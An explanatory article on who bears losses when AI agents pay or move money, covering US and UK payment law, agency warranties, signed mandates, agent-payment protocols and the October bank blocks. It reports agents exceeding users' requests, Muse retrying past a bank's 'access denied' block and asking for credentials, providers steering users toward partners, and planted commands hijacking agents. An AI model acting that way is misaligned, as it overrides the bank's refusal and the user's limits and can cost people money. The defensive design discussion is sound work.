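In November, Citi added a section to its online agreement on "your responsibility for the actions of third-party AI agents acting on your behalf". Realtid cites a TechCrunch report that this includes losses when the AI tool leaks the customer's login or is hacked. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that the new terms don't increase customers' liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. PNC's agreement instead prohibits outside AI agents from making transactions unless the bank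 specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

The banks can't use these terms to take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which forbids any agreement that waives them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, an agreement can reduce her liability for an unauthorised transfer but can't raise it above what Regulation E allows.

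A term that made Mrs Ortiz pay after a hacker stole her password from the provider would therefore conflict with Regulation E, because the CFPB treats such transfers as unauthorised. Making her responsible for a misreading would change much less, since she probably already bore that loss.

Wells Fargo's demand for proof is a harder case. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the AI agent to stop but it carries on. If she told only the agent, the bank can probably hold her to the agent's payments, with or without the new term. If she told the bank, her notice should be enough under Regulation E, provided the court treats the provider as the person who had her password. She can give that notice by telephone, and the bank can't require proof that she also told the provider.

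The bank must also begin investigating promptly when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, even orally, and must correct any error within one business day of finding it. The CFPB found that one institution had failed to investigate reasonably because it automatically rejected claims from customers who had previously dealt with the merchant involved. A bank that rejected every claim involving an AI agent, without considering what had happened, would risk the same finding.

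JPMorgan Chase states in its website terms that the limits on its liability don't reduce its responsibilities to customers under applicable law. This helps keep the terms lawful, but a customer who reads only the warning about AI agents may not realise that she can still make a claim.

The terms matter more to businesses. Regulation E protects accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes, so a shop whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier does not get the $50 limit on liability. Its rights depend mostly on its agreement with the bank and on Article 4A. Under Article 4A, the bank cannot drop the requirement that a security procedure be commercially reasonable unless the customer has chosen a weaker one.

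### Mrs Ortiz's loss by each route

Suppose in version B the AI agent takes "where it earns more" too literally and sends the $18,000 to the crypto lender offering 9%, which then collapses. Or suppose the agent does nothing wrong, but a thief gets Mrs Ortiz's password or card number and takes the same amount. The table shows how much of the $18,000 she probably could not recover from her bank or card company.

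| Payment method | The AI agent misreads her | A thief gets her password or card number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank transfer | $18,000 | $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out; up to $500 if she is slower and the thief takes more; potentially almost everything if she ignores a statement |
| Credit card | $18,000, unless she can dispute the purchase | $50 at most by law, and usually nothing under the card networks' rules |
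| Wire | $18,000 | $18,000 if the bank followed a reasonable procedure, or nothing if she proves that the leak had no connection with her or anyone she trusted with payments |

If the thief takes all $18,000 in one bank transfer before she learns of the theft, and she reports it promptly, she loses $50 and the bank loses $17,950. If she reports it late, her loss can reach the $500 limit. For example, she learns on Monday that he has her password, he takes $9,000 on Tuesday and another $9,000 on Friday, and she calls the bank the following Monday. She owes $50 for Tuesday's theft. If the bank shows that a call by the end of Wednesday would have prevented Friday's theft, she also owes $450 for that one, and the bank refunds the other $17,500.

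In the worst case, a thief takes $500, the account holder doesn't read the statement that shows it, and the thief takes another $17,500 ten days after the 60-day period ends. Even if she reports both thefts as soon as she finds out, she could lose $17,550, because the limits cap her loss from the first theft at $50 but don't protect her from the second.

The choice of payment method can therefore matter more to Mrs Ortiz than how careful she is, and she may have left that choice to the software. If it picks a wire over a card to save a fee, she could lose $18,000 to a thief instead of nothing. The Consumer Bankers Association has a similar worry about new payment networks built on cryptocurrency, which may charge merchants less than card networks but offer consumers fewer protections. An AI agent that owed her a duty of care should consider the protection as well as the fee.

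A bank loses little when an AI agent misreads its user, so the risk of such mistakes is not by itself a strong reason to refuse the agent. The risk of theft is a better reason, especially if one provider stores many customers' passwords and a single break-in could expose them all. Disputes also cost the bank money, even when it wins. The association expects customers whose software has bought the wrong thing to ask their bank for a refund, even if the provider made the mistake.

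Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase both put the risk on their customers. Wells Fargo lets outside AI agents in, which fits this account of the incentives, but JPMorgan Chase shuts AI agents out, so liability alone can't explain the banks' policies.

### Claims against the provider

If neither the bank nor the merchant has to repay Mrs Ortiz, she can try to recover the loss from the AI agent's provider. Goodwin thinks this is where "the real risk lives", because the payment statutes don't divide losses between users and providers. A court would have to look at what the user asked for, how the AI agent understood it and what records exist.

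Goodwin gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that she had obviously wanted a ticket she could use, and the provider could answer that she got what she asked for. Mrs Ortiz's claim over the crypto lender would be similar, since the lender did offer to pay more interest.

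Even a good claim may be impractical to pursue. Most online services require users to go to arbitration, which prevents them from joining a class action, and speakers at the association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims alone. Courts usually don't allow product defect claims for purely financial losses. Any cap on damages in the provider's terms could also reduce what a user can recover.

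Less obviously, Regulation E might apply to the provider itself. The regulation covers any company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, even if the company doesn't hold the consumer's account. If the company has no agreement with the consumer's bank, it may take over much of the responsibility for handling errors.

A provider that merely stores Mrs Ortiz's bank password hasn't issued a device in the ordinary sense. One that gives her its own wallet and lets her use it to order payments from her bank account looks much more like the payment apps that the CFPB already treats as covered. Coverage would help her after a theft, but if the provider's software got a payment wrong, the provider could still argue that she had authorised it.

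Regulators could act where individual claims are too small to pursue. A provider that claims to work for the user while secretly taking a commission from a merchant may be violating the federal ban on deceiving consumers. One symposium participant suggested that states license AI providers as they license money transmitters, and require a bond to cover consumers' losses. Others objected that licensing would burden new companies. Money transmitters can spend $1 million and two years getting licences across the country.

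### UK reimbursement rules

A UK payment firm must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35. Unlike Regulation E, however, the UK rules can leave a customer to bear the whole loss if she deliberately or through gross negligence fails to keep her password safe. A bank could argue that giving the password to an AI agent is such a failure.

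Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. These rules don't cover an AI agent's mistake when no fraudster is involved. They might cover a payment the software made on a forged invoice that Mrs Ortiz never saw, if a court or ombudsman accepted that deceiving the software counts as deceiving her.

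## How an AI agent can prove what it is allowed to do

A human agent who claims authority he doesn't have is personally liable for the claim. Under section 6.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, anyone who purports to make a contract for another person, without the power to bind that person, gives the third party an implied warranty of authority. He then owes the third party its losses, including the profit it expected from the deal. Suppose Mrs Ortiz's nephew orders an $18,000 roof in her name without her authority, and the roofer would have made a $4,000 profit. If the contract doesn't bind her, the nephew owes the roofer the $4,000.

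An agent who acts without authority can be liable to the third party even if he honestly believed he had it. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1903, a stockbroker called Starkey had presented the Bank of England with a power of attorney to transfer some government stock, not knowing that one of the stock's two owners had forged the other's signature. The Bank had to replace the stock, and Starkey had to repay the Bank. An agent escapes this liability if the principal later ratifies what he did, if he told the third party that he gave no warranty of his authority, or if the third party knew that he lacked it.

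A bank that deals with an AI agent would like someone to be liable as Starkey was. The software can't be, because it isn't a person and has no money. If it is only Mrs Ortiz's tool, she is giving the order herself and nobody is claiming to act for her. The provider might be liable, because when its software sends the bank a message stating that it acts for Mrs Ortiz, a court could treat the message as the provider's own claim. If the bank later had to restore her $18,000 because the software had no authority, the bank could then recover the money from the provider. Courts have yet to settle this, and a provider that sells its product "as is" could notify banks that it gives no warranty.

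The warranty also depends on somebody claiming to be an agent. Software that logs in with Mrs Ortiz's password makes no such claim.

### Why a password proves nothing about scope

A correct password shows only that whoever typed it knows it. The password is the same for a $5 payment and an $18,000 one, so the bank can't tell from it which one Mrs Ortiz allowed. It doesn't expire, and she can't withdraw it from the software without changing it for herself. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) calls this arrangement "impersonation rather than delegation". The software often passes on the customer's one-time code too, so a second check at login doesn't show what the customer allowed either.

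According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*, only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI, and merchants have no standard way to learn what the customer approved.

### How a signed mandate works

A signed mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an AI agent to do. Mrs Ortiz first chooses the limits. Goodwin recommends specifying the type of transaction, the amount, the permitted merchants, the timing, and how much discretion the software has over anything the user left out. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* suggests that banks also require a human to confirm payments above a certain size. Mrs Ortiz might start with the limits suggested earlier ($500 for a bill and $5,000 for a transfer to an insured account in her own name) and tighten them. The software could pay only five companies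 that already bill her and move no more than $5,000 in any month, and the mandate would end on 30 June.

She then signs it. Her phone holds a private key, a long secret number that never leaves the device, and her bank holds the matching public key. When she approves the text with her fingerprint, the phone uses the private key to calculate a signature from the text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If somebody later changes $5,000 to $50,000, the signature no longer fits, and nobody can make a new one without her phone.

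The AI agent has its own public and private keys, and the mandate includes the public key. With each payment request, the agent sends the mandate and signs the request with its private key. A criminal who copies the mandate from the provider's files can't use it as he could a copied password, because he doesn't have the private key needed to sign requests.

The bank now has to check that Mrs Ortiz's signature fits the mandate, that the request comes from the software the mandate names, that the payment is within the limits, that the mandate hasn't expired and that she hasn't revoked it. A request for $18,000 fails on the amount. An ordinary program can make all these checks and give the same answer every time, which an AI model can't guarantee. For this reason, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, puts the AI's reasoning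 in one layer and authorisation in a separate layer that follows fixed rules. A planted message that fools the model then can't change the result of comparing $18,000 with the $5,000 limit.

A signature alone can't prove that a payment is within the monthly limit, because it doesn't show what the software has already spent. Four transfers of $4,500 are each below $5,000 but total $18,000. The bank can keep count because all the money leaves through its own systems. A shop that receives a mandate with a total budget of $500 can't tell that another shop took $400 of it an hour earlier, so the card issuer, or someone else who sees every purchase, has to keep count.

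Revocation works only if the bank finds out about it, and Mrs Ortiz can turn off her AI agent in the provider's app without the bank noticing. One solution is for the bank to check a register of revoked mandates before every payment. Another is to give the agent credentials that last only a few minutes, so that it must soon request new ones and can't get them once she has revoked its permission. Under Goodwin's standard, a change should take effect before the next transaction.

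No register will list a customer's death or loss of capacity unless somebody reports it, and her signature will still match the text afterwards. An expiry date is a crude safeguard, but it at least stops the software from spending on her authority for years after she dies.

A bank that accepts mandates also takes on the job of enforcing them. If it receives the mandate and pays the $18,000 anyway, it can't reasonably say it believed the software had authority for that sum, and it could hardly claim against the provider for breach of its implied warranty when it already had the true limit on file.

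Payment rules in the UK and the EU complicate standing mandates. They generally require "strong customer authentication", which combines two of three elements: something the payer knows, something she has and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The payer must also be aware of the amount and the payee. A fingerprint in March can't show that Mrs Ortiz knew about a payee that the software chose in May. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the lawyer David Tilbury suggests ways round this under the current rules, such as letting a customer approve a list of trusted merchants so that later payments to them need no further authentication.

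### Competing protocols

Researchers published the basic design before most of today's consumer agents existed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons. Under this scheme, a website receives linked records that identify the user and the AI agent, along with a "delegation token" in which the user authorises the agent and sets its limits. The paper also describes how to turn permissions written in everyday language into structured access rules that people can audit.

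Google applied a similar idea to shopping in September 2025 with its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to its documentation, existing payment systems assume a human buyer and can't securely check an AI agent's authority. With AP2, a buyer who is present signs the exact basket and price. In 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, and released version 0.2, which adds payments when the buyer is absent. For example, an AI agent could buy tickets the moment they go on sale, using instructions the buyer authorised in advance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard the industry will end up with incompatible models of AI payment, each with its own meanings and security.

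In March 2026 Mastercard and Google launched Verifiable Intent, which concentrates on the evidence that remains after a purchase, while AP2 covers the exchange of mandates during it. Mastercard describes Verifiable Intent as a "tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized", which shops and card issuers can consult if something goes wrong. The companies designed it to fit AP2 and to work with other protocols.

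Visa has put more emphasis on the identity of the AI agent. In October 2025 it published its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which the agent signs the web messages it sends to a shop. According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, the shop can learn from these messages whether the agent is valid, whether it has a specific shopping task, who the customer is, and whether the agent can pay. The specifications initially covered only Visa's network, though Visa said it was working with standards bodies to align them with other systems.

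A valid agent may still exceed its user's limits. Visa addresses this partly through its rules for providers. As Goodwin summarises them, a provider must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. The shop therefore relies on the provider to enforce the limits. The provider's honesty matters much less if the bank can read the mandate itself.

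Registration does give the shop an identifiable company behind the software, which is much of what the implied warranty gave the Bank of England. The network can fine a provider that breaks its rules, and users can still sue a provider that follows them if the software exceeded its authority. But these are a card network's rules, so they would not help Mrs Ortiz's bank when the $18,000 leaves as an ordinary transfer.

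The networks are now trying to recognise each other's agents. Forkast reports that on 10 September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a "Know Your Agent" framework, with shared certification requirements and a way to trace an agent's operator across networks. Nine days earlier EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, had released a draft framework for establishing that a consumer delegated a purchase to an AI agent, particularly where her intent has to hold over time. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, raises the question of whether a central body should make identity checks for AI agents compulsory, as regulators already do for banks' customers.

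Meta's protocol is the closest of these to what Mrs Ortiz's bank would need, because it covers accounts as well as purchases. Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service AI, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 on 13 November. A company publishes a file on its website listing what AI agents may do there and how they sign in. The user normally signs in on the company's own page, so the agent never handles her password. She can let the agent view her account, make changes, or both, according to the protocol's website. The company can also choose to let the agent sign in with her password, in which case the company would still know that it was dealing with an AI agent.

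Permission to "make changes" is much vaguer than a limit of $5,000 a month. Companies can define narrower permissions, and an example in the specification separates seeing a customer's orders from changing them. But signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are still on Poppy's list of future features, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a write-up on a South Korean forum for AI developers.

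Mercury, an American company that provides business and personal banking, already accepts transfer requests through Poppy. It says it sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval policy, so the user's own rules at Mercury serve as a mandate. Adoption is uneven. Shopify publishes Poppy files automatically for all its shops, and Muse looks for one on every site it visits, but on 17 November Park found that Mercury and three Shopify shops were still using version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't read.

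### When one AI agent instructs another

Suppose Mrs Ortiz's AI agent asks a second agent, which specialises in savings rates, to make a transfer. The second agent can't use her mandate, because it names the first agent's key. So the first agent signs a new mandate for the second and attaches Mrs Ortiz's.

The new mandate should never be wider than the old one. If Mrs Ortiz's mandate allows the first agent to move $5,000 a month into insured accounts until 30 June, that agent might authorise a second agent to make one transfer of up to $2,000, to one savings bank, today only. Her bank checks both signatures and applies the tighter limit each time, so it would refuse a request for $3,000 because the second mandate doesn't allow it. If a criminal hijacked the first agent and made it write $8,000 into the second mandate, the bank would still allow no more than $5,000, since Mrs Ortiz never authorised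 the rest and an agent, human or AI, can't create authority by claiming to have it.

Even so, narrowing every link doesn't protect her from an agent that hires several helpers. It could give three of them mandates for $5,000 each. Each mandate would be within hers, but together the helpers could move $15,000. The bank can prevent this by counting all spending against the limit in her original mandate. It also has to check the whole chain each time it pays, because if she revokes her mandate, those that depend on it should fail too.

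*Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of signed mandates in which trust starts with a human and there is no central registry. It is one developer's draft, expires on 31 December, and is unrelated to Meta's protocol. Having no registry makes the system easier to join, but if one of the helpers stole the money, the bank couldn't tell from a chain of valid signatures which company to pursue. In human agency, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Under that rule, the first agent's provider would be responsible to Mrs Ortiz for the specialist it hired, if the provider was her agent.

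### Mrs Ortiz's mandate

If Mrs Ortiz had signed the mandate with the $5,000 limit in version B, and the software had used it instead of her password, the bank would know that software had sent the $18,000 order, whose software it was, and that she had not authorised the payment. It could hold the money and ask her without first deciding whether the facts were suspicious enough to put it on inquiry. It would still pay her electricity bill as usual.

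A tight limit costs her money when the software works as it should. Moving $18,000 at $5,000 a month takes four transfers over three months, and at the rates quoted earlier she would lose about $98 in interest compared with moving it all at once. She could avoid the loss by approving the larger transfer herself.

Now suppose she signs a much looser mandate that lets the software send up to $20,000 to any account that "earns more". The $18,000 payment is within the limit, the signatures are genuine and the mandate is current, but the payment can still be wrong in ways the bank's check won't reveal.

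| What goes wrong | Why the mandate doesn't reveal it | What might |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider steers her to a partner's account at 3.3% when 5% is available | The account does earn more than her checking account | Asking her, if the question shows the other rates and the provider's commission |
| The software picks the crypto lender offering 9% | The lender does offer more interest | Asking her, or a mandate that lists the permitted kinds of account |
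| The software overlooks a tax bill and locks the money up for a year | The mandate doesn't mention future bills | Asking her, or a delay long enough for her to remember the bill |
| A criminal's planted command sends the money to him | Her real AI agent signs the request, and the bank can't see what interest the payee pays | Confirming new payees by telephone, with a delay if she can't be reached |

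The user's signature proves that she agreed to the words in the mandate. If an AI agent drafted those words from something she said, the agent may have misunderstood her, and she may have approved the mistake without noticing.

Asking her is the most useful of these checks, but the question, like the notice of a hold, must reach her through a channel the software doesn't control. The bank should therefore show her the payee and amount in its own app or read them to her over the phone.

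Identity companies are building systems for approvals of this kind. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes a specification from the biometrics company iProov. It pauses a sensitive action, shows a human exactly what the software is about to do, and requires proof that a real person approved it. Andrew Bud, iProov's chief executive, distinguishes an agent's permission to act from a human's approval of a specific action. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes x401, a system from the identity company Proof. A key protected by the user's hardware signs evidence linking her verified identity to the terms she approved, and the business receiving the request can check that evidence independently. In x401 the AI agent presents the action for review, so a user who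 relies on the agent's description instead of the terms could still approve the wrong thing.

Tilbury points out that an AI agent that asks its user to confirm every small action is no better than an ordinary checkout, so it makes sense to concentrate on confirming payments to new payees. If Mrs Ortiz's software makes 150 payments a year and only three go to someone new, she answers three telephone calls, and a criminal who plants a command has to get past one of those calls.

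She could also build a delay into the mandate, such as two business days before any first payment to a new payee. The laws on holds mostly require the bank to suspect something, but here the bank would only be following her instructions. The delay helps against theft and oversights if somebody looks at the account in the meantime. It does very little against a partner's mediocre savings rate, which will look just as reasonable after the delay.

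### What six banks want on record

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint set of principles for purchases by AI agents. The principles cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that they are voluntary and have no timetable. The banks plan a further paper on how to put them into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

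Under the safety principle, much as with a signed mandate, consumers should control what they authorise, and payment details should pass by secure methods that others can audit. The banks worry about software that asks customers for their card details and types them into websites (The Standard, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). They also want records of the customer's instructions, identity checks and intent, which would help in fraud investigations and disputes.

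The transparency principle addresses the provider's conflicts of interest, the problem that mandates handle worst. The banks point out that a provider might favour certain products or payment methods because they pay it more commission or cost it less in computing. They want the provider to disclose that an AI agent is involved, whom it acts for and how it makes decisions, including any sponsored options. This would help Mrs Ortiz with a partner's savings account, but the principles cover only payments from consumers to merchants.

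Customers seem to share the worry. In research cited in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), 50% of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% were willing to let an AI agent both shop and pay.

The banks also propose that liability should reflect where a risk or error entered the transaction, and that disputes should involve everyone concerned. Good records would make this workable in simple cases. If a bank pays after a mandate has expired, the dates show that the bank made the mistake. If the payment was within the limits but the software bought the wrong thing, the provider may be at fault, or the user may be for signing a careless mandate.

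A hijacking is harder to trace, because the mandate and the payment request will both look normal. Someone would need to see the web page or message that the agent read just before it sent the request. Tilbury recommends that companies keep a timestamped log of the agent's inputs, outputs and each step of its decisions. But such a log would contain much of what Mrs Ortiz read and wrote that day, including her private email, and under the banks' privacy principle each company should see only the data it needs.

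## Banks and online shops that shut out AI agents

If Mrs Ortiz's bank accepted signed mandates, it could check each order against her limits and pay the ones that fit. Most large American banks have no such system yet. In October 2026 several of them began blocking all outside AI agents, a month after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse.

Unlike the refusals and holds described so far, a block stops an AI agent because it is software. A bank that refuses a suspect payment, such as one where the agent is also the payee, can pay once the customer explains. By contrast, Mrs Ortiz can't lift a block by confirming that she wants the payment, and her AI agent can't get past it by being honest, although she can log in and make the payment herself. The rules on agents' authority and the hold laws depend on reasonable suspicion about a particular order, so they don't justify a block. To justify one, a bank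 relies on its contract with the customer and on the absence of any law requiring it to deal with her software.

### The October blocks

Meta launched Muse on 8 September. Bank shares came under pressure that month after Muse topped the app download charts and investors worried that customers would use it to move their savings, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank wouldn't let in "just any outside agent". He warned of rogue agents and said "it could be thousands of them", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. A spokeswoman said the same day that the bank was already blocking outside agents.

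The other institutions followed within ten days.

| Institution | Date | What it stops | What it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Outside AI agents that log in as the customer, pay bills or send money | Reading balances and some other data through connectors such as Plaid, which links bank accounts to apps |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits AI agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable | Reading balances through authorised connectors |
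| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Unauthorised AI agents, including Muse | Connections for balances and research, still in development |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Outside AI agents that log in or transact on its platforms | Limited read-only access through certain open banking providers |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 October, in press reports | Outside AI agents on its platforms | Not reported |

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking Muse and similar agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to the National Law Review.

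Wells Fargo instead let AI agents in at the customer's risk. American Express went further and became an authorised connection inside Muse, which lets users limit and withdraw the software's access.

The banks that restricted AI agents don't appear to have lifted their restrictions, and JPMorgan Chase has extended its block to purchases that AI agents make with customers' credit cards, according to The Straits Times' *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*. In Singapore, OCBC and Standard Chartered have also blocked outside AI agents. DBS, another Singapore bank, discourages customers from sharing their passwords but is studying how AI agents could safely make lower-risk transactions. No customer or provider appears to have sued a bank over a block.

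### What the AI agents had done

On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had found AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Some had attempted things that seemed to go beyond the customers' requests, and some had contacted the banks' call centres. Two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking AI agents, but IBTimes UK points out that the claims about the agents' behaviour came only from Axios.

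The reports don't describe any incident in detail or give the number of incidents, and Gulf News notes that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue AI agents on its platforms. In many cases customers had handed over their passwords, though a later CBS News interview with an Axios reporter, summarised in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), raised the possibility that some AI agents had got in without permission.

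A test by The Straits Times, which involved only one account, showed that a block can fail against software that simply tries again. A reporter told Muse to open an OCBC account, and the bank's site returned an "access denied" page. Muse kept trying without further prompting, reached the login page and asked the reporter for her credentials. It was arguably following her instruction, but the bank had refused access, and a human assistant would probably have gone back to her at that point.

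### Whether a block protects the customer

Security is the best reason for a block, because a password login doesn't show the bank who is using the account. The National Law Review reports that criminals are already running phishing campaigns with fake AI agents. A bank that accepts password logins from real AI agents has trouble spotting the fake ones. A block also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which are hard to catch with a list of warning signs.

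Unclear liability is a weaker reason to shut out AI agents. Bank of America says its restriction will stay until it has protocols for deciding who pays when an agent gets a payment wrong. But the customer probably already bears the loss when an agent simply misreads something, so the uncertainty matters mainly when an agent is hijacked.

Suppose a block stops Mrs Ortiz's AI agent from moving the $18,000 to an insured account paying 3.3% to 5%. If she makes the transfer herself a week later, she loses $11 to $17 in interest. Blocking such orders is then worthwhile for customers like her if more than about one in 1,000 would have been an unrefunded theft. If she never makes the transfer, the threshold rises to the 3% to 5% worked out earlier. Nobody seems to have published a theft rate for payments by AI agents, but if it were 3% to 5%, some victims would probably have appeared in the October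 reports.

Blocking AI agents can also make them harder to recognise. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, yet Amazon's robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may read, bars 99 named agents from the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). A provider that expects the same treatment has little reason to identify its agents, and without that identification a bank lacks the information it most needs.

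### The $47 billion in cheap deposits

Banks lend out money that customers leave in checking accounts, and they pay very little for it. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. The Paypers (2026) reports an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. He thinks AI agents could force the banks to pay that interest by moving customers' idle cash into accounts with higher rates.

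That figure is more of an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, including next week's rent money and the cash businesses hold for wages. If software led banks to pay that rate on a quarter of the deposits, the cost would be about $12 billion.

The bank's incentive is still large even with a single customer. If Mrs Ortiz's $18,000 leaves and her bank has to replace it at 3%, the bank pays $540 a year for money that used to cost it $18. In the earlier example, the bank had to refund one payment in 1,000 because of theft, which cost it about $18 per payment on average. Thefts would have to reach nearly 3% of payments to cost the bank as much as the lost deposit.

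This doesn't prove that the banks are protecting their margins. Wells Fargo has as much reason as the other two to fear losing cheap deposits, but it didn't block AI agents. JPMorgan Chase's block on card purchases probably costs it fee income and doesn't help it keep deposits, so concern about fraud and disputes explains the block better.

JPMorgan Chase is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn the customer more. The bank evidently accepts software moving customers' money when the bank controls the software. This is consistent with a concern for security, because the bank can test its own program, but it would look more like self-interest if Smart Cash never moved money to a competitor.

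The controlled channels that some banks are developing should provide better evidence of their motives. A transfer to an insured account in Mrs Ortiz's own name is one of the safest things an AI agent can do with her money, because the money stays hers, but it is also one of the most expensive for her bank. If the bank's official channel eventually lets AI agents pay bills and shops but forbids this transfer, it will be hard to believe that the bank is thinking mainly of her safety.

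Bankers can also defend paying low interest on deposits on public grounds, since deposits fund lending. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* adds that AI agents could make a bank run worse by moving many customers' money at once. These are serious concerns for regulators, but they are reasons for Mrs Ortiz to accept a poor rate for other people's benefit. A bank that blocks her agent for these reasons shouldn't tell her that the block is for her protection.

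### Providers, investors and regulators

Meta argues that Muse is safer than its critics suggest, because the model never sees the user's passwords. Meta's Poppy protocol is meant to show companies when a personal AI agent is acting for a customer. The investor David Sacks accepts part of the banks' case. He calls read-only access a sensible interim step and thinks letting software move money with the customer's login is a different kind of risk. But he denies that customers who share their passwords are taking part in a cyberattack, and he wants banks to support AI agents that users direct, as American Express does.

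PYMNTS found that 37% of the heaviest AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances. It also found that consumers want an AI agent to ask before it completes a purchase. Bank of America's chief executive says he wants something similar for money leaving an account.

The Paypers reports that US regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how a customer authorises software and who is liable when it goes wrong. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. The head of Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority, has publicly urged people not to give AI agents their account details. The authority is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol so that AI agents can make payments securely. The Business Times argues that blocks are useful mainly because they buy time. It prefers the protocol to indefinite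 blocks and to blanket permission that leaves customers to bear the losses.

### Section 1033 and the consumer's representative

US banks may have less freedom to block AI agents from account data than from payments. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to information about their own accounts. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement this right, which would have required banks to supply the data free of charge to consumers and "authorized third parties" through a dedicated connection. One aim was to stop third parties from logging in with customers' passwords and copying what appears on the screen.

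Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The largest banks' compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. By then the bureau had begun to reconsider the rule, and in August 2026 it sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a consumer's authorised representative.

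The second question matters because the Act defines a consumer to include an agent, trustee or representative acting for an individual. If "representative" covers any company a customer has authorised, the provider of Mrs Ortiz's AI agent could probably demand her data. If the bureau reads it to mean only someone who owes her an agent's duties, a provider that disclaims those duties might not qualify. The provider would then have to choose between disclaiming them and obtaining her records.

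Even the 2024 rule wouldn't have required a bank to let software order payments through its website. The banks made the same distinction in October, when they kept read-only connections open but shut out AI agents that log in with passwords. The National Law Review expects a revised rule to strengthen the banks' position if it makes a permissioned connection the official route and lets them charge reasonable fees. JPMorgan Chase has already moved to charge companies such as Plaid. High enough fees could keep small providers out almost as effectively as a block.

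### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US litigation about shutting out AI agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. In a letter sent on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the assistant from Amazon's systems and putting customers' data at risk. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

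Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The federal Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because "AI agents don't have eyeballs". Amazon made $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. In a later filing, quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026), Amazon denied that advertising was its real concern and said its reputation would suffer when customers missed cheaper products and faster delivery.

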